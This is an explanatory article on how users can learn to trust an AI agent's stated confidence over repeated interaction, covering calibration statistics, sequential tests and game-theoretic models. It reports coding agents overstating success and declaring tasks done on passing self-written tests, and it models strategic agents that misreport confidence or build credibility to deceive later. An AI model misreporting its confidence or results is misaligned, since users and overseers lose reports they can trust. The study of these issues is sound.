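# Learning how far to trust an AI agent's confidence over repeated interaction

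## Confidence, accuracy and trust over many exchanges

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as repairing software or searching documents, as well as answering questions. Many agents report how confident they are in a result, and the person or other AI agent relying on the result must decide how far to trust that report. In a single exchange, the listener has little else to go on. Over many exchanges, the listener also builds up a track record of past cases in which both the agent's reported confidence and the outcome are known. Researchers who study learned trust ask what a listener can learn from this record and how much of it people and machines actually use.

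Suppose a programmer gives small repairs to a coding agent. Each time, the agent says it is 90% sure that its fix works, but only 70% of its fixes do.

After the first task, the programmer has one report and one outcome. If the fix works, she has learned almost nothing, because an agent whose 90% was accurate would usually succeed too. If it fails, she has some reason to be suspicious, because this agent fails three times as often as an accurate 90% would imply. But an agent whose 90% was accurate would still fail one time in ten, and this could be one of those times.

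After thirty tasks, with ordinary luck, she has seen 21 fixes work and nine fail. An agent that was right 90% of the time would average 27 successes, and it would do as badly as 21 only about once in 500 such runs. So she can be fairly sure that 90% is too high. She cannot be sure that 70% is the right figure instead: the usual 95% interval around 21 successes in 30 runs from about 52% to 83%. (How fast the evidence mounts in between is a question for statistical theory.)

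### The basic terms

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that an agent reports or implies for one answer or task. "This should work now" implies a probability without giving a number. Accuracy is the share of tasks the agent gets right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to report confidence, gives the standard definition: among answers to which the agent assigns confidence *p*, a share *p* should be correct. An agent is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy. The programmer's agent is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

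Discrimination, a separate property, is how well stated confidence separates an agent's right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence does not separate the two at all, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. The table compares the programmer's agent, A, with two invented rivals that succeed exactly as often.

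| Agent | Reports over 100 tasks | Tasks it gets right | Overconfidence | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all 100 | 70 | 20 points | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | 70% on all 100 | 70 | none | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| C | 90% on 60, 40% on the other 40 | 70 (54 and 16) | none | 0.79 | 0.15 |

A and B are equally accurate but differ in calibration. B is perfectly calibrated, yet its reports are useless for deciding which fixes to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) states that, in general, an agent that always reports its overall accuracy has no calibration error, even though it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. With C, the programmer could catch 24 of the 30 failures by reviewing only the 40 low-confidence fixes.

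The last column gives the Brier score, which depends on both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the agent's stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower is better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this score because an agent gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. Without the squaring, the average of stated probability minus outcome is a signed calibration gap, positive for an overconfident agent and negative for an underconfident one. A's score of 0.25 is what an agent would get by saying 50% every time.

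A track record lets the programmer correct only one of A's two faults. Once she has seen enough outcomes, she can read "90%" as "about 70%", which makes A as useful to her as B. But she cannot make either as useful as C, because A and B each report the same confidence on every task.

### Believing an agent and relying on it

"Trust" can mean believing that the agent is probably right, or relying on it by acting on its answer or delegating work to it. One often changes without the other. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) gives a simple model of how they are linked. A user can do a task herself at cost *e* and be certain of success, or pay an agent a smaller fee *c* and risk failure. Success is worth *r* to her. She does better to delegate when she believes the agent's chance of success is above 1 − (*e* − *c*)/*r*.

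Suppose a working fix is worth 100 to the programmer, the agent costs 10, and doing the job herself costs 30. The threshold for delegating is then 80%. She delegates if she believes the agent's stated confidence of 90%, but does the work herself if she has learned that it succeeds 70% of the time. If her own labour costs 50 instead, the threshold falls to 60% and she delegates in both cases. A researcher who saw only how often she delegated would then wrongly conclude that she had learned nothing, even though her belief had dropped by 20 points.

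In the model of Arghal and colleagues, a user finds out whether the agent would have succeeded only if she delegates to it. Because of this selective feedback, a user who gives up on an agent early stops collecting the evidence that might have changed her mind.

Delegating does not guarantee that she sees the true outcome either. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents chains of 20 successive requests drawn from the histories of real software projects, and checked each submission against tests that the agents could not see. The agents declared a request done once their own tests passed, even when those tests missed a mistake. Having models review the code did not solve the problem, because they judged correctly whether a finished implementation was correct only 53% of the time. A programmer who counts every "done" as a success would therefore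 record some failures as successes. The thirty outcomes in the example are useful only because each was determined by something other than the agent's own claim.

### Trust in a message and trust in a source

Models of trust differ in whether outcomes change the listener's assumptions about a source. In a single-turn trust model, trust in a message depends only on that message and on fixed assumptions about its source. Those assumptions can be well informed. For example, the programmer may have heard that coding agents exaggerate, and may subtract 20 points from any confidence one reports. Her trust is still single-turn if she would subtract the same 20 points after seeing thirty outcomes. In a reputation model, trust also depends on the source's past, and each outcome revises it. She may then trust a report of "90%" more or less on the thirtieth task than on the first.

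In an experiment reported in *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), participants judged over 50 rounds whether an AI was right, with only its stated confidence to go on. The researchers estimate that people initially took a report of 50% to mean about a 65% chance of being right. On the same average starting curve, a report of 90% corresponds to about an 89% chance, so a new user with that curve would take the programmer's agent almost at its word. A single-turn model would keep the curve fixed, whereas a reputation model lets it change with experience.

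A user can learn from experience about an agent's ability (how often it succeeds), the bias in its confidence (the regular gap between the confidence it reports and how often it is right), and its honesty (whether it reports what it believes). From her thirty outcomes, the programmer can estimate the agent's ability at about 70% and its bias at about 20 points. She can learn almost nothing from them about its honesty, because an agent that sincerely believes its 90% and one that privately expects 70% would leave the same record.

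If the agent's error is sincere and steady, the user can subtract it, but an agent that chooses its reports to win work may change them once she starts to discount them, which makes this a problem for game theory. Arghal and colleagues also point out that a single piece of evidence can move her beliefs about the agent's ability and honesty in opposite directions. For example, a report of low confidence is evidence of honesty, because an agent that earns a fee only when the user delegates has a reason to hide its doubts. It is also evidence of lower ability, because a more able agent would run into fewer tasks that it expects to fail.

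### How far current models overstate their chances

Some recent measurements have found gaps much larger than the example's 20 points. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model put a probability on each and then tried them all. Thirteen dropped out on inspection, mostly because they had already been solved or were defectively stated. On the remaining 87, its average stated chance was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

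The same forecasts were fairly good at separating the conjectures the model solved from those it did not, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. A mathematician deciding where to spend computing time could use that ranking and ignore the percentages. But the gap between the model's confidence and its success rate would probably be a different size in ordinary work. The model picked its own problems and kept only those it rated highly, which tends to select the ones it has overrated.

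A coding study matches the example more closely because the researchers chose the tasks. For *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding changes to real software. After an agent finished a task, a second agent running on the same model inspected the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

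| Model | Average estimate after the work | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

These agents overstated their chances by 34 to 55 points, and their estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered the estimates by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, that instruction lowered estimates about equally for good and bad patches, and Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction fitted to the outcomes calibrated its estimates far better. The programmer makes the same kind of correction when she reads 90% as 70%, and both corrections leave the ranking of patches as poor as before.

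All three of those models have newer successors, and the newer evidence is more mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested models on 41 invented finance questions that they had to answer from a folder of documents. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, behaved much like the programmer's agent. When the folder held only the relevant documents, its stated confidence was at least 90% on every answer and averaged about 98%, but it was right 83% of the time. On the same questions, the accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 roughly matched its stated confidence in its most confident answers. The test was small, and its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, so the true gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy is probably narrower.

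Some models err in the other direction. Across 200 multiple-choice questions, ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four types of question they tried. Five of their fifteen models scored worse than one that guessed at random and reported that it was guessing. The direction of the error can even differ between versions of one product. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked coding agents to score their own reconstructions of existing programs from 0 to 100, then compared those scores with results on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated its work, sometimes giving scores in the mid-90s to reconstructions that earned less than 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points. The researchers asked the older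 two models for scores during the task and the newer two afterwards, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, a user who had learned to subtract 20 points from Opus 4.8's scores would usually have made Opus 5's less accurate by doing the same.

A general warning that AI is overconfident is thus a poor substitute for a record of how a particular agent has performed on a particular kind of work. It is much less clear whether users build such a record in their heads and how accurate it becomes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls for studies that follow users over time to see whether their trust approaches an agent's true reliability. Theory can establish what a listener could learn from a record and how an agent might exploit its reputation. Experiments test what people and AI agents actually learn when a researcher controls the outcomes. Observing systems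 in use can help show whether the same learning happens when users choose their own tasks and may never find out that an answer was wrong.

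## Statistical theory: one message against a track record

In a single-turn model, the listener uses a fixed function *f* to convert the agent's stated confidence *s* into her own estimate of the probability that it is right. She relies on the agent if *f*(*s*) is at least her threshold *t*. A listener who takes reports at face value uses *f*(*s*) = *s*, and one who subtracts 20 points from every report uses *f*(*s*) = *s* − 0.2.

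In a reputation model, the listener does not know the mapping, so she starts with several candidates and assigns each a probability. After each outcome, she applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each candidate's probability by the chance of that outcome under that candidate, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. She estimates the next report's accuracy by averaging the candidates' values for it, weighted by their current probabilities. The single-turn model is the special case in which one candidate starts with probability 1 and stays there whatever the outcomes.

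*Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) uses the term "recalibrated confidence" for the probability that an adviser is right given the confidence she states. Its example is two classmates who both scored 70% on the last maths test. Anna is 90% confident that she can solve an equation, and Emma is 70% confident. But Anna thought she had scored 100% on the test, while Emma thought she had scored 60%. Correcting for those errors gives Anna a chance of about 60% and Emma about 80%, so Emma is the better one to ask even though she is less confident.

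### Ten outcomes in the running example

Suppose the programmer considers only two possibilities for her coding agent. When it says it is 90% confident, it is right 90% of the time if it is calibrated and 70% of the time if it is overconfident. She starts with even odds between the two.

A miss has a 30% chance if the agent is overconfident and a 10% chance if it is calibrated, so each miss multiplies the odds of overconfidence by 3. A hit has a 70% chance if the agent is overconfident and a 90% chance if it is calibrated, so each hit multiplies the odds by 7/9, or about 0.78. Starting from even odds, seven hits and three misses bring the odds to 3³ × (7/9)⁷, or about 4.6 to 1, which is an 82% chance that the agent is overconfident. The next answer it gives with 90% confidence then has a 0.82 × 70% + 0.18 × 90%, or about 73.5%, chance of being correct.

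| Outcomes so far | Odds that the agent is overconfident | Worth of the next "90%", reputation model | Worth of the next "90%", single-turn model at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 80% | 90% |
| One hit | 0.78 to 1 | 81.3% | 90% |
| One miss | 3 to 1 | 75% | 90% |
| 7 hits, 3 misses | 4.7 to 1 | 73.5% | 90% |
| 21 hits, 9 misses | 100 to 1 | 70.2% | 90% |

Her starting odds matter less as outcomes accumulate. If she had started at 9 to 1 in favour of the agent being calibrated, after ten outcomes she would treat its next "90%" as about 83%, and with a threshold of 80% she would still delegate. After thirty outcomes she would treat it as about 72%, close to the figure she reaches from even odds.

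The order of hits and misses makes no difference. A Bayesian ends with the same belief whether she takes in independent pieces of evidence one at a time or all at once, as Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) point out in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. But if a single wrong assumption about a database breaks three fixes, the misses are not independent. The programmer has seen something closer to one miss than three, so multiplying the odds by 27 would be a mistake. Under a similar rule for reports in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), only distinct underlying observations count as evidence, so a report that merely relays an earlier one leaves the correct belief unchanged.

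### Why a confident miss should count for more

From an even start, one hit adds 1.25 points to the programmer's estimate of how likely the next "90%" is to be right, and one miss subtracts 5. This difference follows from unbiased updating, not from a bias against the agent. Before the first outcome, she expects a hit with probability 80%, and an 80% chance of gaining 1.25 points exactly balances a 20% chance of losing 5. If the two steps were the same size, she could predict that her estimate would rise on average, and she should already have raised it. The less expected outcome therefore has to move her estimate further. In terms of odds, it takes between four and five hits to undo one miss.

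How strongly a miss counts depends on the confidence that came with it. Li and Steyvers identify a confident error as the most informative signal that an AI is overconfident. But suppose the agent says 50%, and a user is comparing "right 50% of the time" with "right 30%". A miss then multiplies the odds of overconfidence by only 1.4, while a hit multiplies them by 0.6, so the hit is the stronger evidence. Finding that people lose trust faster than they gain it is therefore not enough to show a bias. An experimenter would have to show that the losses are larger, relative to the gains, than Bayes' rule implies for the confidence the agent reported.

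### How many exchanges it takes to detect overconfidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. A miss adds ln 3, or 1.099, to the log-odds of overconfidence, and a hit subtracts 0.251. If the agent is in fact right 70% of the time, the average gain per exchange is

0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 ≈ 0.154.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates, a standard measure of how quickly data from one distribution count as evidence against another. It is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln 20, or about 3 nats, so reaching them takes about 20 exchanges at an average of 0.154 nats each.

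The statistician Abraham Wald developed this kind of test in the 1940s. *Near-Optimal Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (2022) restates the result that, as the divergence becomes small, the expected time to reject a false hypothesis approaches ln(1/α) divided by the divergence, where α is the accepted risk of rejecting a true one. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to an α of 5%. The true average in the example is slightly above 20, because the last miss usually pushes the odds past the target. No other procedure would be faster on average. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) cites Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's proof that, when this kind of test chooses between two hypotheses, no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

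The number of tasks needed to reach 20 to 1 varies widely between runs. Three misses in the first four tasks are enough, as are four in the first nine or six in the first twenty. An agent that happens to miss less often can keep its reputation for much longer.

The size of the gap matters most. If the agent's true accuracy is 80% and the programmer compares 90% with 80%, the average evidence falls to 0.044 nats and she needs about 67 exchanges. The table gives the same calculation for other cases. Its last row uses the averages Kaddour and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates of its own work, as if every estimate were the same.

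| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Average evidence per exchange (nats) | Exchanges to reach 20-to-1 odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 0.154 | 20 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.044 | 67 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.012 | 245 |
| 99% | 89% | 0.169 | 18 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.020 | 147 |
| 73% | 35% | 0.314 | 10 |

*Sequential algorithms for testing identity and closeness of distributions* (2022) gives an approximation that explains the pattern. For small gaps, the divergence is about the squared gap divided by 2*s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the stated confidence. Halving the gap therefore roughly quadruples the number of exchanges needed. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) is small near certainty, which is why a user can detect a 10-point exaggeration in about 18 exchanges when the agent says 99% but needs about 147 when it says 60%. An attentive user who works with an agent regularly should notice gross overconfidence within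 a few days, but she could use it for months without being able to tell that it exaggerates by five points.

A user who keeps checking the record needs a test that remains valid under repeated checking. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, explain that classical tests of calibration are valid only if the tester fixes the evaluation period in advance. Someone who runs one after every task and stops at the first bad result will wrongly reject too many calibrated agents. They propose tests built on e-values, which are measures of evidence that remain valid whenever the tester stops. The programmer's odds are an e-value if they start even. If the agent is calibrated, each outcome multiplies them by 1 on average (0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3), and the chance that they ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 5%. Because she can stop at any time, the evidence is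 somewhat weaker. For 21 successes in 30, the e-value of 100 shows only that a calibrated agent would produce such a record at most 1 time in 100, while the earlier calculation for a run of fixed length gave 1 in 500.

These calculations also assume that one of the two candidates is true. If the agent is right 80% of the time and the programmer considers only 70% and 90%, the log-odds drift by about 0.019 nats per exchange, an eighth of the earlier rate, and the programmer will settle on a wrong value either way. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) notes that in such cases a sequential test can need more observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size. The programmer can naturally fix this by letting the accuracy take any value from 0 to 1.

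### Learning accuracy by counting successes

The Beta-Bernoulli rule does this with two numbers, α and β, which are the parameters of a Beta distribution describing the learner's belief about the agent's accuracy (this α is unrelated to the error rate above). As *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) describes, a success changes Beta(α, β) to Beta(α + 1, β), and a failure changes it to Beta(α, β + 1). Her estimate of the accuracy is α/(α + β). If she starts with Beta(1, 1), which treats every accuracy as equally likely, seven successes and three failures lead to Beta(8, 4) and an estimate of 67%, and 21 successes and nine failures lead to an estimate of 69%.

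The starting parameters work like a record of imagined past outcomes. Biswas and colleagues describe the sum of these parameters as a measure of "stickiness", since a large sum makes the belief hard to move. A programmer who starts at Beta(9, 1), with an average of 90% and the weight of ten outcomes, would estimate 80% after seven hits and three misses. If she starts at Beta(90, 10), with the same average but the weight of 100 outcomes, she would estimate 88%.

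In this form the rule ignores stated confidence. This does no harm with agent A, which always says 90%. With agent C, which says 90% on 60 tasks in every 100 and 40% on the rest, the rule's estimate settles at 70% for every task. At the earlier prices the programmer's threshold is 80%, so she never delegates and nets 70 per task (100 for the fix, less 30 for her labour). If she keeps a separate count for each confidence level, she learns to delegate the tasks on which C says 90%. She nets 80 on those and 70 on the ones she does herself, an average of 76.

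Separate counts also work better when the tasks change. If C gets harder tasks and reports 40% confidence on 80 of every 100 and 90% on the rest, its overall accuracy falls to 50%. A learner with one pooled count would keep expecting 70% until she had seen enough failures. With separate counts, she would notice the change at once because C would report 40% more often, provided that its 90% and 40% reports still corresponded to the same success rates as before.

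However, keeping a separate count for each confidence level leaves less evidence for each one. Thirty tasks with C would typically give 18 reports of 90% and 12 of 40%, and an agent that used every percentage from 1 to 99 would leave most counts almost empty. A learner can instead assume that stated confidence and the chance of being right are related in a simple way. In the curve that Li and Steyvers fit to people, for example, the log-odds of being right are a straight-line function of the log-odds of the stated confidence. If the line has a slope of 1 and reports of 90% are right 70% of the time, then reports of 95% are right about 83% of the time and reports of 80% about 51%. The learner can then use outcomes at one level to estimate accuracy at all the others, although the estimates are only as good as the assumed shape.

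Accuracy can also depend on the subject. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) presents a reputation model for an AI model that consults other models. It estimates each adviser's chance of being right from the adviser's identity, the central model's internal representation of the question, and the content of the answer. Every adviser starts at 50%, and each verified outcome shifts the estimates, with smaller shifts as uncertainty falls. The formula has no separate term for the adviser's stated confidence.

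Feng and colleagues also derive a threshold for when the central model should consult an adviser. Let κ be the model's accuracy on its own, ρ its accuracy with trustworthy advice, and δ the accuracy it loses when the advice is bad. If ρ is above κ and δ is positive, the model should consult when the most reliable adviser's estimated chance of being right is at least δ/(ρ + δ − κ). With ρ at 90% and δ at 10 points, the threshold is one third for a model that is right 70% of the time alone and two thirds for one that is right 85% of the time. The option of working alone matters because even the best adviser may be bad. When the researchers removed that option, kept only the weighting of advisers, and made more of the advice misleading, accuracy on harder tasks eventually fell below that of not consulting.

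### When outcomes appear only after relying

So far the programmer has learned the outcome of every task. If she learns it only when she delegates, a short run of bad luck can end the learning. Suppose that she starts from even odds and delegates only while she believes the agent's next "90%" has at least an 80% chance of being right. A first miss within the first five tasks takes her estimate below 80%, so she stops delegating. With a perfectly calibrated agent this happens 41% of the time. Counting later misses as well, she eventually abandons a calibrated agent for good slightly more than half the time. She would also eventually abandon an overconfident agent, and rightly. Her only lasting error is therefore excessive distrust, because she corrects excessive trust as she keeps delegating but sees no further outcomes once she stops.

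Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this the hot stove effect. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that it does not require complete avoidance. In his example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, she draws ten more; otherwise, she draws one more. Her final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7% of the time. This happens because ten more draws pull a positive first average closer to zero than one more draw pulls a negative one. A first average of +1 shrinks to an expected +1/6, while one of −1 shrinks only to an expected −2/3.

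Bayes' rule removes part of this problem. Denrell proves that Bayesian learners' final beliefs average out to the prior mean, even if they sample less after bad results. But he also shows that, with normal distributions, most learners end up below that mean, while a minority with good early results end up far enough above it to balance the average. So if a thousand programmers each tried one agent from the same varied pool, most could end up too pessimistic even if none of them reasoned badly.

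A learner can avoid the trap by sometimes relying on an agent that looks slightly worse than the alternative. Thompson sampling is a standard way to do this, and *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) explains it for the Beta-Bernoulli case. The learner draws an accuracy at random from her Beta distribution and acts as if it were true, rather than acting on her average estimate. With Beta(8, 4) and a threshold of 80%, the programmer would still delegate about 16% of the time. After 21 hits and nine misses, she would delegate about 7% of the time, because the evidence against the agent is stronger.

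Even the best learner can make extra mistakes when she sees outcomes only for the cases she accepts. Computer scientists call this kind of feedback "apple tasting", because one finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. In *Apple Tasting*, Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023) considered problems in which some rule in a known set classifies every case correctly. With full feedback, the number of mistakes over *T* rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to *T*. With apple-tasting feedback, it can also grow in proportion to √*T*. For some problems, a learner who would stop making mistakes under full feedback goes on making them, at a falling rate, because she has to keep testing cases that she would otherwise reject.

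Checking only some results creates a different bias if the choice depends on how the results look. Suppose the programmer accepts 100 fixes from agent A, of which 70 are good and 30 are bad. She later examines 15 of the bad ones, because something seemed wrong, but only seven of the good ones. Her record then shows seven successes in 22 cases, or 32%, although the true rate is 70%. If she chooses which fixes to examine by stated confidence alone, the success rate she records at each confidence level stays accurate on average, but she learns nothing directly about levels she never checks.

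### When the agent changes

Old outcomes are less informative if the agent has since changed. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 commercial access points to language models every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes across 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights, which users might have expected to stay fixed. The method detects shifts in the probabilities that a model assigns to words, so some of the changes may have had little effect on accuracy, but users have no simple way to check. *Silent Updates* (2026) reviews earlier studies showing that commercial AI services can change substantially, often without explicit notice.

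The usual remedy is to give older outcomes less weight. In *Active Search for High Recall* (2017), the learner multiplies the old success and failure counts by a factor γ, slightly below 1, before adding each new outcome. With γ = 0.95, an outcome from 20 tasks ago has about a third of the weight of the latest one. Alternatively, the learner can count only the most recent outcomes.

Suppose the programmer has seen agent A succeed on 70 of 100 tasks, and the developer then replaces the underlying model with one that is right 90% of the time. After 20 more tasks with 18 successes, a plain count gives 88 out of 120, or 73%, while the discounted count gives about 83%, above her threshold of 80%. But discounting makes the estimate less precise when the agent's accuracy doesn't change. At a steady accuracy of 70%, the discounted estimate has a standard error of about seven points however long she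 uses the agent, while the plain count's standard error falls to about 1.5 points after 1,000 tasks.

Forgetting is consistent with Bayes' rule. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) shows that if a learner's model allows the quantity of interest to drift, correct updating resembles an exponential moving average, in which older data count for less. The plain Beta-Bernoulli rule weights all data equally because it assumes that accuracy never changes. The right amount of forgetting depends on how often the agent changes, which most users can only guess. An announced new version is easier to handle, because the user knows when to drop most of her old correction.

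Discounting can also undo some of the damage from selective feedback. If old counts fade even while she is not using the agent, her belief drifts back towards its starting point, and she eventually tries the agent again.

### When a fixed mapping is good enough

A reputation model adds little if the agent's calibration is already known. Suppose a tester has observed 900 successes in 1,000 tasks on which the agent said 90%, with the same version and the same kind of work. A programmer who starts from a Beta(900, 100) prior and then sees seven successes and three failures still estimates 89.8%. She could in practice take the agent's stated confidence at face value and keep no record, but only if the measured calibration applies to her tasks and to the model she is using.

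Using the agent only rarely has a similar effect. After five exchanges with the overconfident agent, the evidence on average amounts to odds of only about 2 to 1, so a good initial guess about agents in general matters more than those exchanges. Even a long record won't change her decision if every plausible accuracy falls on the same side of her threshold, as both 70% and 90% do when her own labour costs 50.

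A listener who never learns the outcomes cannot use the calculations above, but she can still judge a source by whether it agrees with her. In *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call this belief-based updating, as opposed to outcome-based updating. If someone says that the Earth is flat, the listener becomes slightly more inclined to believe it and, at the same time, trusts the speaker less. They summarise simulations from *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018), in which isolated agents received ten reports on a yes-or-no question and started out expecting the source to be right about two thirds of the time. Agents that revised their trust in this way ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of agents that kept it fixed, though they did slightly worse with fairly reliable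 sources. Revising trust helped only when the agents already knew how often the statement tended to be true.

A listener who shares a source's errors may take them for signs of quality. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) reports an experiment in which participants who received no feedback gave higher trust ratings to an adviser who shared their bias than to an unbiased one. Participants who learned the right answer after each trial trusted the bias-sharing adviser least. A programmer who never finds out whether an agent's fixes worked is therefore likely to be safer applying a fixed discount to its confidence, based on other people's measurements, than trusting it more whenever it agrees with her.

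## Game theory: agents that gain from sounding sure

A user can measure and subtract an agent's exaggeration if it is fixed, as assumed so far. But an agent that gains when a user relies on it has a reason to report whatever confidence will make her do so. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, mostly for human advisers. They ask how much a listener can learn from a source that may gain by misleading her, and whether expecting to deal with her again keeps the source honest.

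### How costless claims can carry information

Economists call a message cheap talk when it affects the sender and the listener only through what the listener comes to believe. Stated confidence fits this description, since writing "90%" is no harder than writing "30%". Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows the value of some quantity and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. In an equilibrium, neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. They proved that in every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value.

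Suppose an agent's chance of success on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The user wants an accurate estimate of it, while the agent wants her estimate to be 10 points too high. If she took exact figures at face value, the agent would add 10 points to each one. If she then subtracted 10, it would add 20, so exact reporting cannot last. But the agent can credibly say "low" when its chance is below 30% and "high" when it is above. She takes "low" to mean 15% and "high" to mean 65%, the averages of the two ranges. An agent whose chance is exactly 30% wants her to believe 40%, which is midway between 15% and 65%, so it has no preference between the two words. It prefers "low" when its chance is below 30% and "high" when it is above.

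The same model allows as many as five intervals when the bias is 2 points, but only one when the bias is 25 points or more, in which case the agent's words carry no information. Crawford and Sobel showed more generally, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

An agent that earns a fee for every delegated task wants the work whether its chance of success is 10% or 90%, so its interests overlap much less with its user's. If the user knew that the fee was all it cared about, she could learn nothing from its report in a single exchange. The report is informative only if the agent might be honest or expects to deal with her again.

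### Building credibility and spending it

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must repeatedly decide whether to trust a source whose motives are unknown. The source becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. A dishonest source can do this too, and then use its credibility to deceive.

Suppose a user gives even odds that a source is honest, and a dishonest source would tell the truth 60% of the time in early exchanges. If she verifies five reports and all are true, her belief that the source is honest rises to about 93%. One proven lie would reduce it to zero. A dishonest source therefore has a reason to keep telling the truth as long as its future credibility is worth more than the gain from one deception. Deception becomes the better choice when an unusually valuable task comes up or the relationship is about to end. A long record of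 accurate reports on small tasks is therefore weaker evidence about a large one than the calculations in the previous section suggest, which are based on the assumption that the agent behaves the same way on both.

Sources also make honest mistakes, which makes lies harder to identify. Morris (2001) explains in *Political Correctness* that Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque extended Sobel's model to sources with imperfect information. He reports that in their model, a source opposed to the listener's interests still alternates between building its reputation and exploiting it. Both models assume that a good source always tells the truth, an assumption Morris dropped.

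In his two-round model, an adviser receives a signal about which of two equally likely states is true, 0 or 1. A good adviser wants the same decision as the listener, while a bad one always wants her to lean towards 1. In the last round, the good adviser reports truthfully and the bad one always says 1. If the signal is right 90% of the time and the listener thinks the adviser is 50% likely to be good, hearing "1" raises her belief in state 1 from 50% to 63%. If she thinks the adviser is 90% likely to be good, it rises to 83%. Both kinds of adviser therefore want to enter the last round with a good reputation.

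Because bad advisers say 1 more often, saying 1 damages an adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be correct. A good adviser whose signal is 1 may therefore say 0 in the first round, so that the listener will believe her in the second. If she cares enough about later decisions, her first-round advice conveys no information. Reputation also helps the listener in the model, because it leads bad advisers to give less biased advice and reveals which kind of adviser the listener is dealing with. Morris found that these benefits can be larger or smaller than the harm. An honest AI agent that cared about its future influence could face the same problem. If agents that exaggerate often say "90%", it might report less than 90% even when 90% is correct.

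People sometimes give up potential gains to protect their credibility. In a laboratory investment game in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders with private information about returns passed up potentially profitable chances to recommend investing.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal and colleagues apply these ideas to an AI agent that reports its confidence. The agent has two hidden traits, which are independent and do not change. One is honesty: an honest agent always reports its true chance of success, and a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most. The other is ability, which is the share of tasks that are easy for it. Each of the two rounds has the same steps:

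1. The agent learns its true chance of success on the task, which takes one of two values: high for an easy task and low for a hard one.
2. It reports one of those two values.
3. The user either does the task herself, which always works, or pays the agent to do it.
4. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise she sees nothing.
5. She revises her beliefs about its honesty and ability by Bayes' rule.

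The agent receives the fee *c* whenever the user delegates, even if it fails. A strategic agent maximises δ times this round's fee plus (1 − δ) times the next round's, so a large δ makes it short-sighted. The user maximises her expected payoff in the current round, so she never delegates just to learn about the agent.

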